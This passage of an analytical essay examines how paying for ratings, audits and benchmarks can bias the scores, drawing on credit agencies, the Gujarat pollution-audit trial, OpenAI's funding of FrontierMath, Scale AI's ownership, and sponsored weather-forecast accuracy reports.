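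Egan-Jones's own ratings may be an example of this. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that the agency tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Institutions that pay for the ratings may want these upgrades, because they would get the extra income without having to hold as much capital as the rules require for low-rated bonds.

Investor-paid agencies also still have the photocopier problem, since other investors get some of the benefit without paying. Partly because of this, investor-paid agencies never take over the market in Bongaerts's model, even though their ratings are more accurate (*The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies*, 2019). Bongaerts concludes that such ratings leave society worse off because two agencies do the same work. That conclusion seems to depend on how much the second agency disciplines the first, and Xia's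 results suggest that this discipline has some value.

### What the reforms after 2008 changed

The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 increased supervision of the agencies but left issuers paying them. The SEC gained an office that inspects every recognised agency each year. Agencies must disclose more about their methods and past performance, and must keep sales staff out of rating decisions. If an analyst leaves to work for a company they helped to rate, the agency must review the earlier ratings. This rule is milder than the waiting periods that Brundage and colleagues want for AI auditors, because the analyst can take the job without waiting.

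The Act also required federal regulators to remove credit ratings from their rules, so that fewer investors would have to rely on them. A separate SEC rule requires the arranger of a product like a CDO to offer other agencies the information it gives the agency it hired. This could make shopping for ratings riskier, since an agency the arranger rejected can still publish its own rating. But agencies have rarely done so, perhaps because nobody pays them for it.

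Senator Al Franken proposed a more radical change, under which issuers of structured products such as CDOs would still pay for the initial rating, but a public board would pick the agency, for instance by lottery or rotation. The Senate approved the idea by 64 votes to 35 in May 2010, but the final Act instead required the SEC to study the matter. The SEC's report, published in December 2012, recommended a public discussion. This took place the following May, but the SEC never adopted the scheme.

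An agency that gets its work from a board has no customer to lose, but it also has little reason to do the work well unless the board sends more business to accurate agencies. Identifying those agencies would take years. Another proposal would let investors choose the agency while the issuer pays. This would keep some competition for quality, but investors who benefit from high ratings could also choose a lenient agency.

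Issuers still pay for their ratings, despite continued debate about the model. A decade after the financial crisis, SEC chairman Jay Clayton was still asking whether it harmed investors and whether another would suit them better, according to American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish*. The Progressive Policy Institute reported in 2020 that two SEC advisory committees had been examining the question before the pandemic.

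### Private ratings for insurers

The same worry has returned in American life insurance. Insurers have been buying large amounts of private credit, meaning loans and bonds that don't trade on public markets. Many of these have private ratings, which the agency shows only to the borrower and the investors. Outsiders can't compare such a rating with anyone else's, so the risk of public embarrassment does little to keep the agency accurate.

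Insurers' own incentives make this worse. State rules require insurers to hold more capital to cover losses when their investments have lower ratings. Suppose an insurer must hold $1 of capital for every $100 of highly rated debt and $5 for every $100 of lower-rated debt. On a $1 billion portfolio, the higher rating would free $40 million for other uses. An insurer that trusts its own analysis may therefore prefer a generous rating to an accurate one, and so may the borrower. Most of the people who would lose from a mistake are policyholders, who don't choose the agency or see the rating.

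In October 2025 the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, warned that insurers' growing reliance on smaller rating agencies could inflate assessments of creditworthiness. In the United States the main response has come from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators set common standards. Since January 2026 its analysts have been able to challenge ratings they think are wrong by at least three steps.

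Nearly half of all bonds held by life insurers are privately placed, according to *Private credit now dominates life insurer bonds as NAIC rewrites the rulebook* (Rosanes, 2026). In June, *Insurers are funding AI infrastructure* (Lucas, 2026) reported that the association had also questioned the ratings on debt that pays for AI data centres. By September it was adding checks on ratings, valuations and offshore reinsurance, in an effort aimed at $1.2 trillion of private credit, according to *NAIC targets $1.2 trillion in insurer private credit with tighter solvency rules* (Rodriguez, 2026). It has also defended its record in a reply to Senator Elizabeth Warren, according to *Insurance Regulators Defend State-Led Model in Reply to Warren* (Claims Journal, 2026).

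Rosanes (2026), in *Life insurers’ fastest-growing private credit vehicle draws NAIC scrutiny*, reported in October that even Moody's, a rating agency, had warned about rated note feeders. These vehicles turn a stake in a private credit fund into rated debt, which lets an insurer hold less capital against it. Moody's competes with other agencies for this kind of work, so its warning isn't disinterested. Its complaint that the credit risk is untested is still fair, because these vehicles have grown quickly and their ratings haven't yet been through a serious wave of defaults.

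## Does the payer change the score? An audit experiment and AI evaluators

Bond issuers were not randomly assigned to rating agencies, so studies of credit ratings can't fully rule out that something other than the payer changed the scores. A trial in the Indian state of Gujarat did use random assignment. It tested auditors who measured factory pollution, which someone else could measure again a few days later.

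### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Gujarat's High Court set up the usual audit system in 1996 (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). Factories likely to pollute heavily had to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, sampled the waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to the factory and the state regulator. An auditor could work for the same factory for only three years in a row and could lose its certificate for a false report, but the factory still chose and paid the auditor. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory in the sample, cost about $800, while the average price paid for an audit was about $480, so many auditors were probably not taking all the samples.

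The trial ran in 2009 and 2010 and covered all 473 eligible factories in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers put 233 under a new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

| | Usual system | New system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid the auditor | The factory | A central pool |
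| Fee | Negotiated, about $480 on average | Fixed, about $900 |
| Repeat measurements | None that affected the auditor | Unannounced, for a random 20 percent of readings |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, fees from about $700 to $1,050 |

Staff from engineering colleges made the repeat measurements, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit. Near the end of the trial, they also visited a sample of factories under the usual system, which let the researchers compare the auditors' reports with actual conditions.

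Under the usual system, auditors often made up their figures. They reported that 93 percent of factories were within the legal limit for airborne particles, with 73 percent in a narrow band just below it. The colleges found only 19 percent in that band and 59 percent over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory within the limit.

The new system reduced false readings of this kind by about 80 percent. Some auditors still cheated, since 39 percent of the auditors' particle readings fell in the band just below the limit, compared with 14 percent of the colleges' readings. The improvement did not come from hiring more honest auditors, because audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the factories where the new rules applied.

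The factories under the new system then cut their pollution, which about six months after the last audits averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group. In its case study *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, J-PAL, the research network behind the trial, reports this as a 28 percent reduction. The size of the reduction is less certain than the change in reporting, because a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group strongly influenced the estimate. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

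Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator rarely imposed severe penalties for small violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where a factory exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases where a factory exceeded it by less than 50 percent. Factories slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest report. An AI vendor would likewise have little to fear from an honest score if no buyer or regulator acted on it.

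### Was it the payment?

The trial doesn't show how much of the improvement came from changing the payer. The new system also took away the factory's choice of auditor, nearly doubled the fee, introduced repeat measurements and later rewarded accuracy. Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test these changes separately, and they doubt that some of the changes would work alone. If a central pool had paid but factories had still picked the auditor, a reputation for leniency would still have won auditors business. Without repeat measurements, an auditor could have taken the higher fee and kept inventing the readings, perhaps for a bribe.

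The experiment gives some clues about the other parts of the new system. When auditors began to be paid for accuracy in the second year, their readings under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to readings under the old system. The researchers did not randomise the timing, so something else could have caused the rise, but no obvious alternative explains it as well. Repeat measurements also seem to have mattered. Auditors became more accurate at factories under the old system after a college had recently rechecked one of their clients under that system. If each visit had a 20 percent chance of a recheck, an auditor who invented the readings for ten visits would have about a one in nine chance of avoiding any recheck.

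Advocates of a central fund to pay AI evaluators therefore can't promise an 80 percent fall in false reports based on this trial. Repeating the tests probably caused much of the fall, and a fund that only paid evaluators wouldn't do that.

Gujarat changed its audit rules statewide in 2015. According to 3ie, a nonprofit that supported the trial, the revised scheme includes random assignment, a set fee and rechecks by academics. J-PAL adds that software now assigns the auditors, so neither the auditors nor the regulator can influence the match. Factories apparently still pay the fee themselves, which suggests that officials cared more about who chose the auditor than about who paid. No published study seems to measure how well the statewide scheme works, and nobody appears to have repeated the full trial elsewhere.

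South Korea offers a partial test of taking away the client's choice of auditor. Its financial regulator picks the auditor for certain companies, mostly ones it considers likely to manipulate their accounts. Kim and Yi (2009), in *Does auditor designation by the regulatory authority improve audit quality?*, found fewer signs of inflated profits at companies with these auditors. Bae, Kallapur and Rho (2013), in *Does Regulator Selection of Auditors Improve Audit Quality?*, reproduced that result. But when they also compared each company with itself in years when it had picked its own auditor, they found no consistent improvement, and auditors chosen by the regulator put in fewer hours.

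Those auditors may still have wanted to please the company, since it could decide whether to keep them after an appointment that usually lasted only a year or two. Under a more regular system that Korea introduced in 2019, a company chooses its own auditor for six years and the regulator chooses for the next three. In *Does Periodic Audit Firm Designation Improve Financial Reporting Quality?*, Kim and Kim associate this system with better reporting. A quasi-experiment, *The effects of auditor designation by the regulator on auditor decisions*, also suggests that auditors may resist aggressive accounting more when the regulator appoints them, although it used a hypothetical case. All of this evidence is weaker than Gujarat's in one respect, because nobody can independently measure a company's true profit.

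Before 1984, Korea had an even stronger system, in which the accountants' professional body assigned auditors to all clients. Korea dropped this system because people thought auditors with guaranteed clients had no reason to improve. Random assignment of AI evaluators could have the same problem unless better evaluators got more work or more pay.

Beijing did the opposite of Gujarat. For three years the city assigned and paid the firms that verified companies' carbon emissions. In 2016 it made companies choose and pay the verifiers, but it had experts review every report and paid for a second check on about a third of the companies. There was no sign in the first year that companies had moved to more lenient verifiers, though a year is a short time and skilled collusion may leave few traces. In 2022 China's environment ministry disclosed negligence and fraud by four consultants who assessed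 data for the national carbon market (S&P Global, 2022). Still, Beijing's experience suggests that letting vendors pay their evaluators does less harm when somebody else pays to repeat part of the work.

### What OpenAI got for its money

In the best-documented AI case, OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, and got to see most of the questions and answers. This access gave OpenAI an advantage, even though no one graded its answers leniently.

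Epoch AI announced the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024 without naming OpenAI. Its contract required OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that it asked for permission before the announcement but received it only shortly before OpenAI unveiled its o3 model on 20 December. The account gives no date for the contract. In OpenAI's demonstration, o3 scored just over 25 percent, while earlier models had scored less than 2 percent, according to Fortune (2025). Epoch AI disclosed the partnership at that point but didn't yet explain who owned the problems or who could see them.

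That came out in January 2025, after an Epoch contractor complained on the forum LessWrong that contributing mathematicians had not been told. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that, according to the post, most of them had believed only Epoch would use their problems. The contract was only part of the reason they weren't told. It allowed Epoch to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, but Epoch did not do so systematically.

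OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned all of them. It could see the problems and their solutions, except for 50 solutions that Epoch would withhold. Epoch could test any company's models on the benchmark and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems or solutions with anyone else. Rival labs' models could therefore be tested on problems that OpenAI had been able to see.

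Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, first described the withheld set as unseen by OpenAI. According to a later clarification, OpenAI would receive those 50 problems without the solutions, and Epoch was still finalising the set. A lab with good mathematicians could work out at least some of the answers. OpenAI had promised not to train its models on the material, but only verbally, and a commenter on the LessWrong discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* urged Epoch to get the promise in writing.

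OpenAI denied having used the problems to guide o3's development, and no public evidence contradicts this. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, thought that OpenAI had reported the score accurately, but The Decoder quotes him as saying that Epoch could not vouch for it before running its own test on the withheld problems. In April 2025 Epoch tested the public version of o3 and got about 10 percent. The gap shows that users could conclude little from the December figure, but not that the figure was false, because the released model was different, OpenAI may have used more computing power in December, and Epoch used a different selection of problems.

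Even a well-guarded set of 50 problems can detect only large differences. For a model with a true success rate of 25 percent, the standard error on 50 problems is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 50), or about 6 percentage points, so its score would usually fall between 13 and 37 percent. If access to the other problems had raised a model's score by five points, the withheld set would probably not reveal it.

Epoch apologised and changed its practice. It promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose sponsors publicly without being asked. It kept taking OpenAI's money for the benchmark, since OpenAI had already commissioned harder problems. FrontierMath later had 300 problems in its first three tiers and 50 in a fourth, and 12 of the 350 were public. Our World in Data, a website that republishes the scores, tells readers that OpenAI funded the benchmark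 and that OpenAI's models are among those tested.

Disclosure addresses the secrecy but not the unequal access. Epoch could have made access more equal by keeping ownership of the problems, giving every lab the same access, or withholding a larger share of the solutions. OpenAI might have paid less or nothing on those terms, and Epoch had already approached several other potential funders.

### Scorers that sell something else

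Gujarat's auditors also sold consulting to factories. In 2010, 44 percent of factories under the usual system hired an environmental consultant, paying an average of about $680, more than the price of an audit. *What Does Reputation Buy?*, a companion paper by Duflo and colleagues, found some evidence that the more accurate auditors, not the more lenient ones, earned more from both audits and consulting, perhaps because clean factories wanted an auditor the regulator trusted. The researchers could measure the accuracy of only 17 auditors, so the earnings figures are imprecise. Fifteen of the 17 reported less pollution on average than the colleges found, so any financial reward for accuracy was too small to make most auditors report accurately.

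In AI, Arena and Artificial Analysis similarly sell evaluations to labs they also rank, but Scale AI has a more complicated conflict. It became known for supplying labs with training data, such as examples written and graded by people, and it also publishes rankings called the SEAL leaderboards. In June 2025 Meta, which develops its own AI models, paid about $14.3 billion for a 49 percent stake in Scale. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to run Meta's AI work.

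After that deal, Scale was ranking the models of its largest outside investor, of its customers, and of labs that competed with both. There is no public evidence that it favoured Meta. Meta's shares carry no votes, so Scale could argue that it would pass AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, which bars a vendor from controlling its evaluator. But Meta owns nearly half of Scale and has hired its founder, so it can influence the company without votes.

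Google and OpenAI reportedly moved quickly to cut back their work with Scale. They seem to have worried mainly that Meta would learn about their research from the training data they ordered. Scale could have lost these customers even if its leaderboard had been perfectly fair, so their reaction isn't good evidence for the reputation argument.

Selling training data creates a problem even for an honest scorer. Suppose a company hires accountants to write 10,000 practice problems for a lab, then has the same accountants write a public test. Even if nobody leaks a question or changes a mark, the lab's model will probably do well because it has learned what these accountants consider a good answer. Some of the improvement may be real, but the test will exaggerate it if other accountants have different standards. Surge AI, the company behind the GDP.pdf benchmark, also sells training data to labs,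 so it may face the same problem. A scorer in this position could tell users which labs bought data for the skills it tests, and have people who never worked on that data write the questions.

### How to measure client bias

No published study seems to have measured whether an AI scorer favours the vendors that pay it. The Cohere researchers criticised Arena for offering unequal opportunities to test models privately, but they published before Arena launched its paid service, so they could not measure the effect of payment.

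A researcher could start with models that two scorers have both tested, where some of the vendors are clients of scorer A and none are clients of scorer B. For each model, subtract B's score from A's, with both on the same scale. The estimated bias is then

(average gap for clients) − (average gap for non-clients).

Suppose A gives its clients' models an average of 64 and B gives the same models 60, while non-clients' models average 58 from A and 57 from B. A scores its clients' models 4 points higher than B does, but other models only 1 point higher, so A appears to favour its clients by 3 points. This comparison accounts for the clients having better models, because B's scores reflect that too.

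But the two scorers may be testing different skills. If A's test contains more coding and its clients happen to specialise in coding, the 3 points could be deserved. Vendors may also choose a scorer whose tests already suit them. A better study would therefore measure how the gap changed when a vendor became a client. If the clients' gap had been 3 points before they paid and 4 afterwards, while the non-clients' gap stayed at 1, the estimate would fall to 1 point. The comparison of S&P's ratings with Moody's before and after 1974 used the same idea.

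B would ideally run the same questions as A, so that any gap between their scores would come mainly from differences in settings, reruns and marking. B should also take no money from A's clients, or it might favour them too and hide any bias in A's scores. The researcher would need to know when each vendor became A's client. Epoch AI lists its engagements with labs, but Arena and Artificial Analysis don't appear to publish dated lists of all their clients. They could give the dates to a researcher in confidence.

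The small number of vendors is harder to overcome. Two models from one lab tend to have similar gaps, so testing 50 models from one lab is much less informative than testing models from 50 labs. Suppose there are six clients and six non-clients, and that each vendor's average gap varies with a standard deviation of 3 points for reasons unrelated to payment. The standard error of the estimated bias is then 3 × √(1/6 + 1/6), or about 1.7 points, and the study would reliably detect only a bias of about 5 points or more. The hopeful marker who passed 24 borderline answers instead of 20 would add only 2 points, so a study that found no bias could rule out gross favouritism but not an effect of that size.

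An experiment on the marking itself would be more sensitive. The researcher could take borderline answers, label each at random with the name of a client or a non-client, and ask the scorer's staff to mark them. Detecting a difference between pass rates of 50 and 60 percent would take about 400 answers with each kind of label. The same method would work on a language model that marks answers, if its marking instructions reveal who made the model under test. Staff might mark more fairly if they knew about the experiment, so it would be best to mix the answers into their ordinary work, with management's permission.

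Labels can't reveal favouritism in decisions about what to test. To look for it, a researcher could recalculate the ranking before and after every change of method and check whether clients gained more than non-clients. A single change that helps a client is weak evidence of favouritism, since almost any change helps someone. If clients gained from nine changes out of ten, the scorer would need to explain why.

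None of these studies would show what happens when a vendor stops paying, because vendors that leave may differ from those that stay. A funder could test that by paying for a random half of a group of assessments and leaving vendors to pay for the rest. A lottery would choose the evaluator in every case, the fees would be the same, and another team would repeat a sample of the tests without knowing who had paid. Any systematic difference in the scores could be attributed to the payer. Gujarat's trial was too small to make this comparison.

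## What weather forecast verification shows about sponsors and metrics

Repeating an AI test costs money because somebody has to run the model again. Rechecking a weather forecast is free because government stations already record temperature, wind and rain every day. If sponsors still tend to rank first in weather forecast comparisons, faked scores are an unlikely explanation because they would be easy to check.

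ForecastWatch, a company in Ohio, has compared forecasts with weather station records since 2003. Its customers include utilities and energy companies that need to choose a forecaster, as well as forecasters themselves. A few forecasters have paid it for reports that rank them against their rivals.

### How ForecastWatch checks a forecast

ForecastWatch's *Analysis of One- to Five-Day-Out Global 24-Hour Temperature*, sponsored by the forecaster AccuWeather, explains the method in detail. ForecastWatch collects the forecasts that vendors publish on their websites or supply to apps. It collects every vendor's forecast for a given place at the same moment, so that no vendor benefits from newer weather data. In the United States, it starts collecting at 5 p.m. Eastern Standard Time.

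ForecastWatch subtracts the temperature recorded at a weather station from the forecast, ignores the sign and averages the results. Suppose a vendor forecasts highs of 70, 75 and 68°F and the station records 72, 74 and 68°F. The errors are 2, 1 and 0, so the mean absolute error is 1°F. ForecastWatch also reports how often each vendor's forecasts were within 3°F of the actual temperature.

ForecastWatch includes badly wrong forecasts in its scoring. It discards a forecast only if it is incomplete or if a technical fault has clearly garbled it, as with a predicted high of −32,768 degrees.

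Station readings also need checking, since a stuck thermometer makes good forecasts look bad. ForecastWatch announced in *Software Release* (2026) that it now removes readings when a sensor has stuck on an implausible value for twelve hours or more. It also corrected older records with the same fault.

Outsiders can't redo all of this work. Station records are public, but vendors replace the old forecasts on their websites with new ones, and ForecastWatch owns the archive of more than a billion forecasts. A sceptic can still save forecasts for a month and check that month's scores. Each vendor can also recompute its own score from its files, so a scorer that invented figures would run a considerable risk of being caught.

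### Five reports and three winners

In the report that AccuWeather sponsored, ForecastWatch compared five vendors' forecasts from 2015 to 2020 and put AccuWeather first for high temperatures, low temperatures and wind. AccuWeather's average error for high temperatures was 2.75°F, against 2.78°F for The Weather Channel. Its high-temperature forecasts were within 3°F 72.27 percent of the time, against 71.89 percent for The Weather Channel, a difference of about one forecast in 260. The gap probably isn't luck, because each figure is based on millions of forecasts, but it is too small for users of the two apps to notice. AccuWeather's lead in wind speed was much larger, with an average error of 3.39 kilometres per hour against 4.15 for the runner-up, Foreca.

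IBM, which then owned The Weather Channel's app and website through its subsidiary The Weather Company, commissioned a different report on 2017 to 2020, four years that AccuWeather's report also covered. IBM (2021) announced that ForecastWatch had found The Weather Company to be "the overall most accurate provider globally".

The same thing happened again in 2025. In June, The Weather Company (2025) announced that it had come first in a report it had commissioned on 2021 to 2024. The following month, ForecastWatch's *Analysis of 2024 One-to-Five Day Out Forecasts* named Microsoft the most accurate vendor for 2024, with 79.51 percent against The Weather Channel's 79.23. It was Microsoft's third title in a row, although the previous year's edition, ForecastWatch's *Analysis of 1-to-5-day-out Global Forecasts* (2024), used a different counting method. The announcement of the 2024 results featured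 Foreca, a Finnish company that finished third, and disclosed that Foreca was a client.

| Years covered | Sponsor | Vendors | Days ahead | What ForecastWatch counted | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2015–2020 | AccuWeather | 5 | 1–5 | Average errors in temperature and wind | AccuWeather |
| 2017–2020 | IBM | 17 | 1–9 | First places on 84 metrics | The Weather Company |
| 2023 | None named | 22 | 1–5 | First places on 13 metrics, for each location and month | Microsoft |
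| 2024 | None named; Foreca is a client | 15 | 1–5 | Overall accuracy on five temperature and rain measures | Microsoft |
| 2021–2024 | The Weather Company | 25 | 1–14 | First places on 84 metrics | The Weather Company |

There is no sign that ForecastWatch used false data in any of these reports. The reports address different questions, so all their findings could be right.

The two reports had different entry conditions. AccuWeather's report left out Microsoft, which later won ForecastWatch's rankings three years in a row. ForecastWatch's *Global and Regional Weather Forecast Accuracy Overview 2021-2024* limited its top ranking to vendors that forecast 14 days ahead in every category and in all four years, so a company that launched in 2022 with excellent five-day forecasts could not have won.

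Extending the range to 14 days also changes what the title means, because nine of the 14 days lie beyond the range of the reports that Microsoft won. Suppose Microsoft wins 60 percent of its contests with The Weather Channel over days 1 to 5, and The Weather Channel wins 60 percent over days 6 to 14. The Weather Channel's overall share is then

(5 × 40 + 9 × 60) / 14 ≈ 53 percent.

It would win overall, although Microsoft would be the better choice for anyone planning the next few days. These figures are invented, but The Weather Company does say its advantage is larger for 14-day forecasts.

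The choice of stations also matters. In the AccuWeather report, 903 of the roughly 1,200 stations used for 2020 were in the United States and seven were in Africa. An average over those stations mostly measures forecast accuracy in the United States, so it would be little help to a farmer in Kenya.

### What a sponsor can choose

A vendor can work out much of the result before it commissions a report. It has its own forecasts, it can collect its rivals' public ones, and the station records are free. If it leads on temperature but trails on rain, it can pay for a comparison of temperature forecasts. Similarly, banks that arranged CDOs ran the rating agencies' software before asking for a rating.

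There is no evidence that AccuWeather or IBM did this. Each may have asked about the forecasts its customers use. AccuWeather's website even carries an earlier edition, ForecastWatch's *Analysis of One- to Five-Day-Out Global Temperature, Probability of Precipitation* (2018), in which The Weather Channel had the best low-temperature forecasts. That edition and the next one also scored forecasts of the chance of rain, which the 2015–2020 edition dropped without explanation. Dropping them didn't obviously favour AccuWeather, which had come first for precipitation in the 2015–2018 edition, *Analysis of Combined One- to Five-Day-Out Global Temperature* (2020).

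Still, all three commissioned reports in the table rank the sponsor first, which could happen without anyone falsifying temperature data. Outsiders also can't tell whether any vendor has commissioned a report, scored badly and kept it private.

Sponsors then write their own advertising claims from the results. IBM advertised that The Weather Company was "3.5x more likely to be the most accurate", a figure IBM calculated itself from ForecastWatch's data. The Weather Company's 2025 press release quotes ForecastWatch as naming it the leader in each region, but its brochure on the same report, *All forecasts are not created equal* (2025), claims the lead in seven of eight regions. The two claims may rest on different measures, but a customer reading either one could not tell.

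A vendor can also change scorers. AccuWeather now dismisses rivals' accuracy claims as "based on one source and a few weather parameters", a description that also fits the ForecastWatch report it sponsored. It cites a study of the 2024 hurricane season by the market research company Kantar, which found AccuWeather's forecasts more accurate than those of the US National Hurricane Center. Kantar (2025) measured errors in predicted landfall locations, but also which source predicted each storm first and how effectively each communicated. Early warning is valuable, but a forecaster could be first to predict every hurricane by also predicting many that never form, so a count of first warnings means little without a count of false alarms.

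### Why counting wins can mislead

Both reports that ranked The Weather Company first compared vendors by counting first-place finishes. This method can mislead even if all the underlying numbers are correct.

Suppose vendors A and B compete on ten temperature metrics. A's error is 0.01°F smaller than B's on eight of them and 1°F larger on the other two. A has four times as many wins, so it could advertise that it is four times as likely to be the most accurate. But its eight wins add up to only 0.08°F, while its two losses add up to 2°F. Averaged over the ten metrics, A's error is larger than B's by

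(2 − 0.08) / 10 = 0.192°F.

A count of wins also depends on who else competes. Suppose A and B each win 50 contests out of 100. Then C enters with forecasts almost identical to B's and takes half of B's wins, leaving A with 50 and B and C with 25 each. A is now "twice as likely" as its nearest rival to come first, although neither A nor B has changed its forecasts. The Weather Channel and Weather Underground, which both belonged to IBM, were a similar pair, with high-temperature errors of 2.78 and 2.79°F in AccuWeather's report. Counting wins would have hurt IBM, because its two brands would have taken first places from each other.

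Many of the 84 metrics measure nearly the same skill, so having that many helps less than it might seem. According to The Weather Company's brochure, 36 of them concern temperature, 18 precipitation, 16 wind and 14 cloud cover. In AccuWeather's report, ranking the five vendors by average error gives the same order as ranking them by the share of forecasts within 3°F, both for high temperatures and for lows. A scorer that counted both metrics would credit the best vendor twice for the same skill.

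Overlapping measures can also decide a ranking based on averages. ForecastWatch runs a free website, ForecastAdvisor, which scores vendors in individual cities by averaging four percentages: high temperature forecasts within 3°F, low temperature forecasts within 3°F, correct rain or snow forecasts in the icon, and correct rain or snow forecasts in the text. In one of its tables, Microsoft beat The Weather Channel by 83.71 percent to 83.60. Microsoft was 14 points behind on high temperatures but led on the other three measures.

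Two of Microsoft's three wins were for the icon and the text, and each company's icon score was the same as its text score. If ForecastAdvisor had counted rain once instead of twice, The Weather Channel would have won by 80.65 to 79.50. One more correct temperature forecast would also have put The Weather Channel ahead, since the percentages fit a single month with about 90 forecasts from each company.

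Counting wins does not explain every disagreement in the table. Microsoft won the 2023 report on first places, with 34.73 percent of them against 26.86 percent for The Weather Channel. For that year, ForecastWatch's reports more likely disagree because they differ in how many days ahead they cover and in their mix of metrics. Microsoft's share also shows that a vendor can hold the overall title of most accurate in the world while failing to come first about two times out of three.

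AI vendors make the same kind of claim when they announce that a new model ranks first on, say, 12 of 16 benchmarks. A buyer needs to know how large the wins were, how many of the 12 tested coding, and which rivals the vendor included.

### Awards on a fixed scale

Counting wins avoids the problem of averaging measurements in incompatible units, such as degrees and kilometres per hour. The Most Accurate Forecast Awards, which ForecastWatch launched in August 2026, solve this problem better (ForecastWatch, 2026).

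ForecastWatch converts each error to a score from 0 to 100. For every measure, region and number of days ahead, it used forecasters' errors over several past years to fix four points on the scale, which it connects with straight lines. A perfect forecast scores 100, an error that only the best 5 percent of forecasters matched scores 92, the median error scores 72, and an error at the 90th percentile, near the worst, scores 40.

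Suppose the last three of those errors are 2, 3 and 5°F. A vendor with an average error of 2.5°F then scores 82, and one with an average error of 4°F scores 56. Between 2 and 3°F, an advantage of 0.01°F adds 0.2 points and a disadvantage of 1°F subtracts 20. On this scale, A's eight tiny wins would add 1.6 points and its two heavy losses would subtract 40, so B would score higher. A vendor nearly identical to B could enter without changing either score, because the scale depends on past errors and stays fixed from year to year. ForecastWatch also shows the plain error in degrees beside the score.

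Vendors pay no entry fee and cannot pay for a ranking, but they must have supplied 12 continuous months of data. Microsoft won the main consumer award for days 1 to 7 in North America, Europe and Asia Pacific. For days 8 to 14, Foreca won in North America and Asia Pacific, and Pelmorex won in Europe. The Weather Company is not among the announced winners. The announcement doesn't list the other entrants, so readers can't tell whether the company lost or didn't compete.

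Even with a good scale, the scorer must choose what to measure. The main consumer awards are for "All Metrics", which ForecastWatch (2026) defines as high temperature, low temperature and wind. This leaves out rain, which many people open a weather app to check. Rain forecasts are harder to score fairly, partly because a forecaster may deliberately overstate the chance of rain.

ForecastWatch also decides which vendors compete with each other. In June 2026 it moved Wettermanufaktur, which sells forecasts to energy companies, from the consumer group to the enterprise group, where Wettermanufaktur won four awards two months later. The move looks correct given the company's customers, and it changed which vendors Wettermanufaktur had to beat without affecting any accuracy scores.

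A scorer must also decide how much data is enough. In May 2026, ForecastWatch's "best" American forecast of high temperatures 14 days ahead came from a vendor with 43 forecasts, while vendors with full coverage had more than 26,000. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 6°F, chance moves an average of 43 by about 0.9°F and an average of 26,000 by about 0.04°F. The 43 forecasts might also have come from places where the weather is easy to forecast. ForecastAdvisor notes that Key West, Florida, is easier to forecast than Minot, North Dakota. ForecastWatch has since restricted such comparisons to vendors with similar coverage, corrected its old benchmarks and described the mistake publicly.

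Vendors still provide part of ForecastWatch's income. Its *Marketing & Sales* page invites them to "turn technical accuracy into a commercial weapon" by buying a licence to advertise standings such as "Top Quartile". A buyer may learn very little from such a claim, even if it is accurate. An average vendor has a one in four chance of landing in the top quarter on any one comparison. If it can search ten unrelated combinations of region, metric and days ahead, its chance of finding at least one such result is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94 percent.

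Buyers may also find it harder to learn who was in the other three quarters. In April 2026 ForecastWatch (2026) introduced anonymous participation along with its new peer groups. Its founder, Eric Floehr, credited the peer groups with much of the growth in the number of forecasters it covers, which now exceeds 50. Anonymity may well persuade more vendors to be measured, which helps them improve, but it makes the results less useful to a buyer choosing between two named companies.

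### A public forecaster that marks itself

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) is a publicly funded forecaster that publishes evaluations of its own work. It has less room to choose flattering measures than a sponsor of a ForecastWatch report, even though self-assessment is usually the weakest kind of evaluation, because it agreed its headline scores with its member states and publishes a consistent set of graphs each year. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* describes how representatives of those states then review the results.

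Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* that ECMWF leads other centres overall on upper-air forecasts, which describe the large-scale flow of the atmosphere. They concede that other centres have partly taken the lead on forecasts of surface conditions, especially in the short range.

ECMWF also published a graph that showed no clear recent progress. It goes back to 1981 and tracks how many days ahead ECMWF can forecast the pressure pattern about five kilometres up before the correlation between forecast and actual departures from normal conditions drops below 80 percent. ECMWF published the error of its six-day forecast too, which had just fallen to its lowest value in both hemispheres. A company choosing graphs for a brochure would probably have used only the six-day error.

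Public funding doesn't make the choice of metric neutral. ECMWF's evaluation concentrates on upper-air forecasts, where ECMWF does best. This focus has a good scientific basis, because the large-scale flow shapes the weather several days later. But someone who only wanted tomorrow's temperature might reasonably rank the forecasting centres differently.

### The AI Weather Quest

ECMWF also runs the AI Weather Quest, a live competition in which teams use AI to forecast average conditions for two future weeks, days 19 to 25 and days 26 to 32 after the starting date. According to ECMWF's *Evaluation System*, submissions close before ECMWF publishes the forecasts online on day 5, two weeks before the first forecast week begins. Teams can't train their models on the weather they are forecasting, because it hasn't happened yet.

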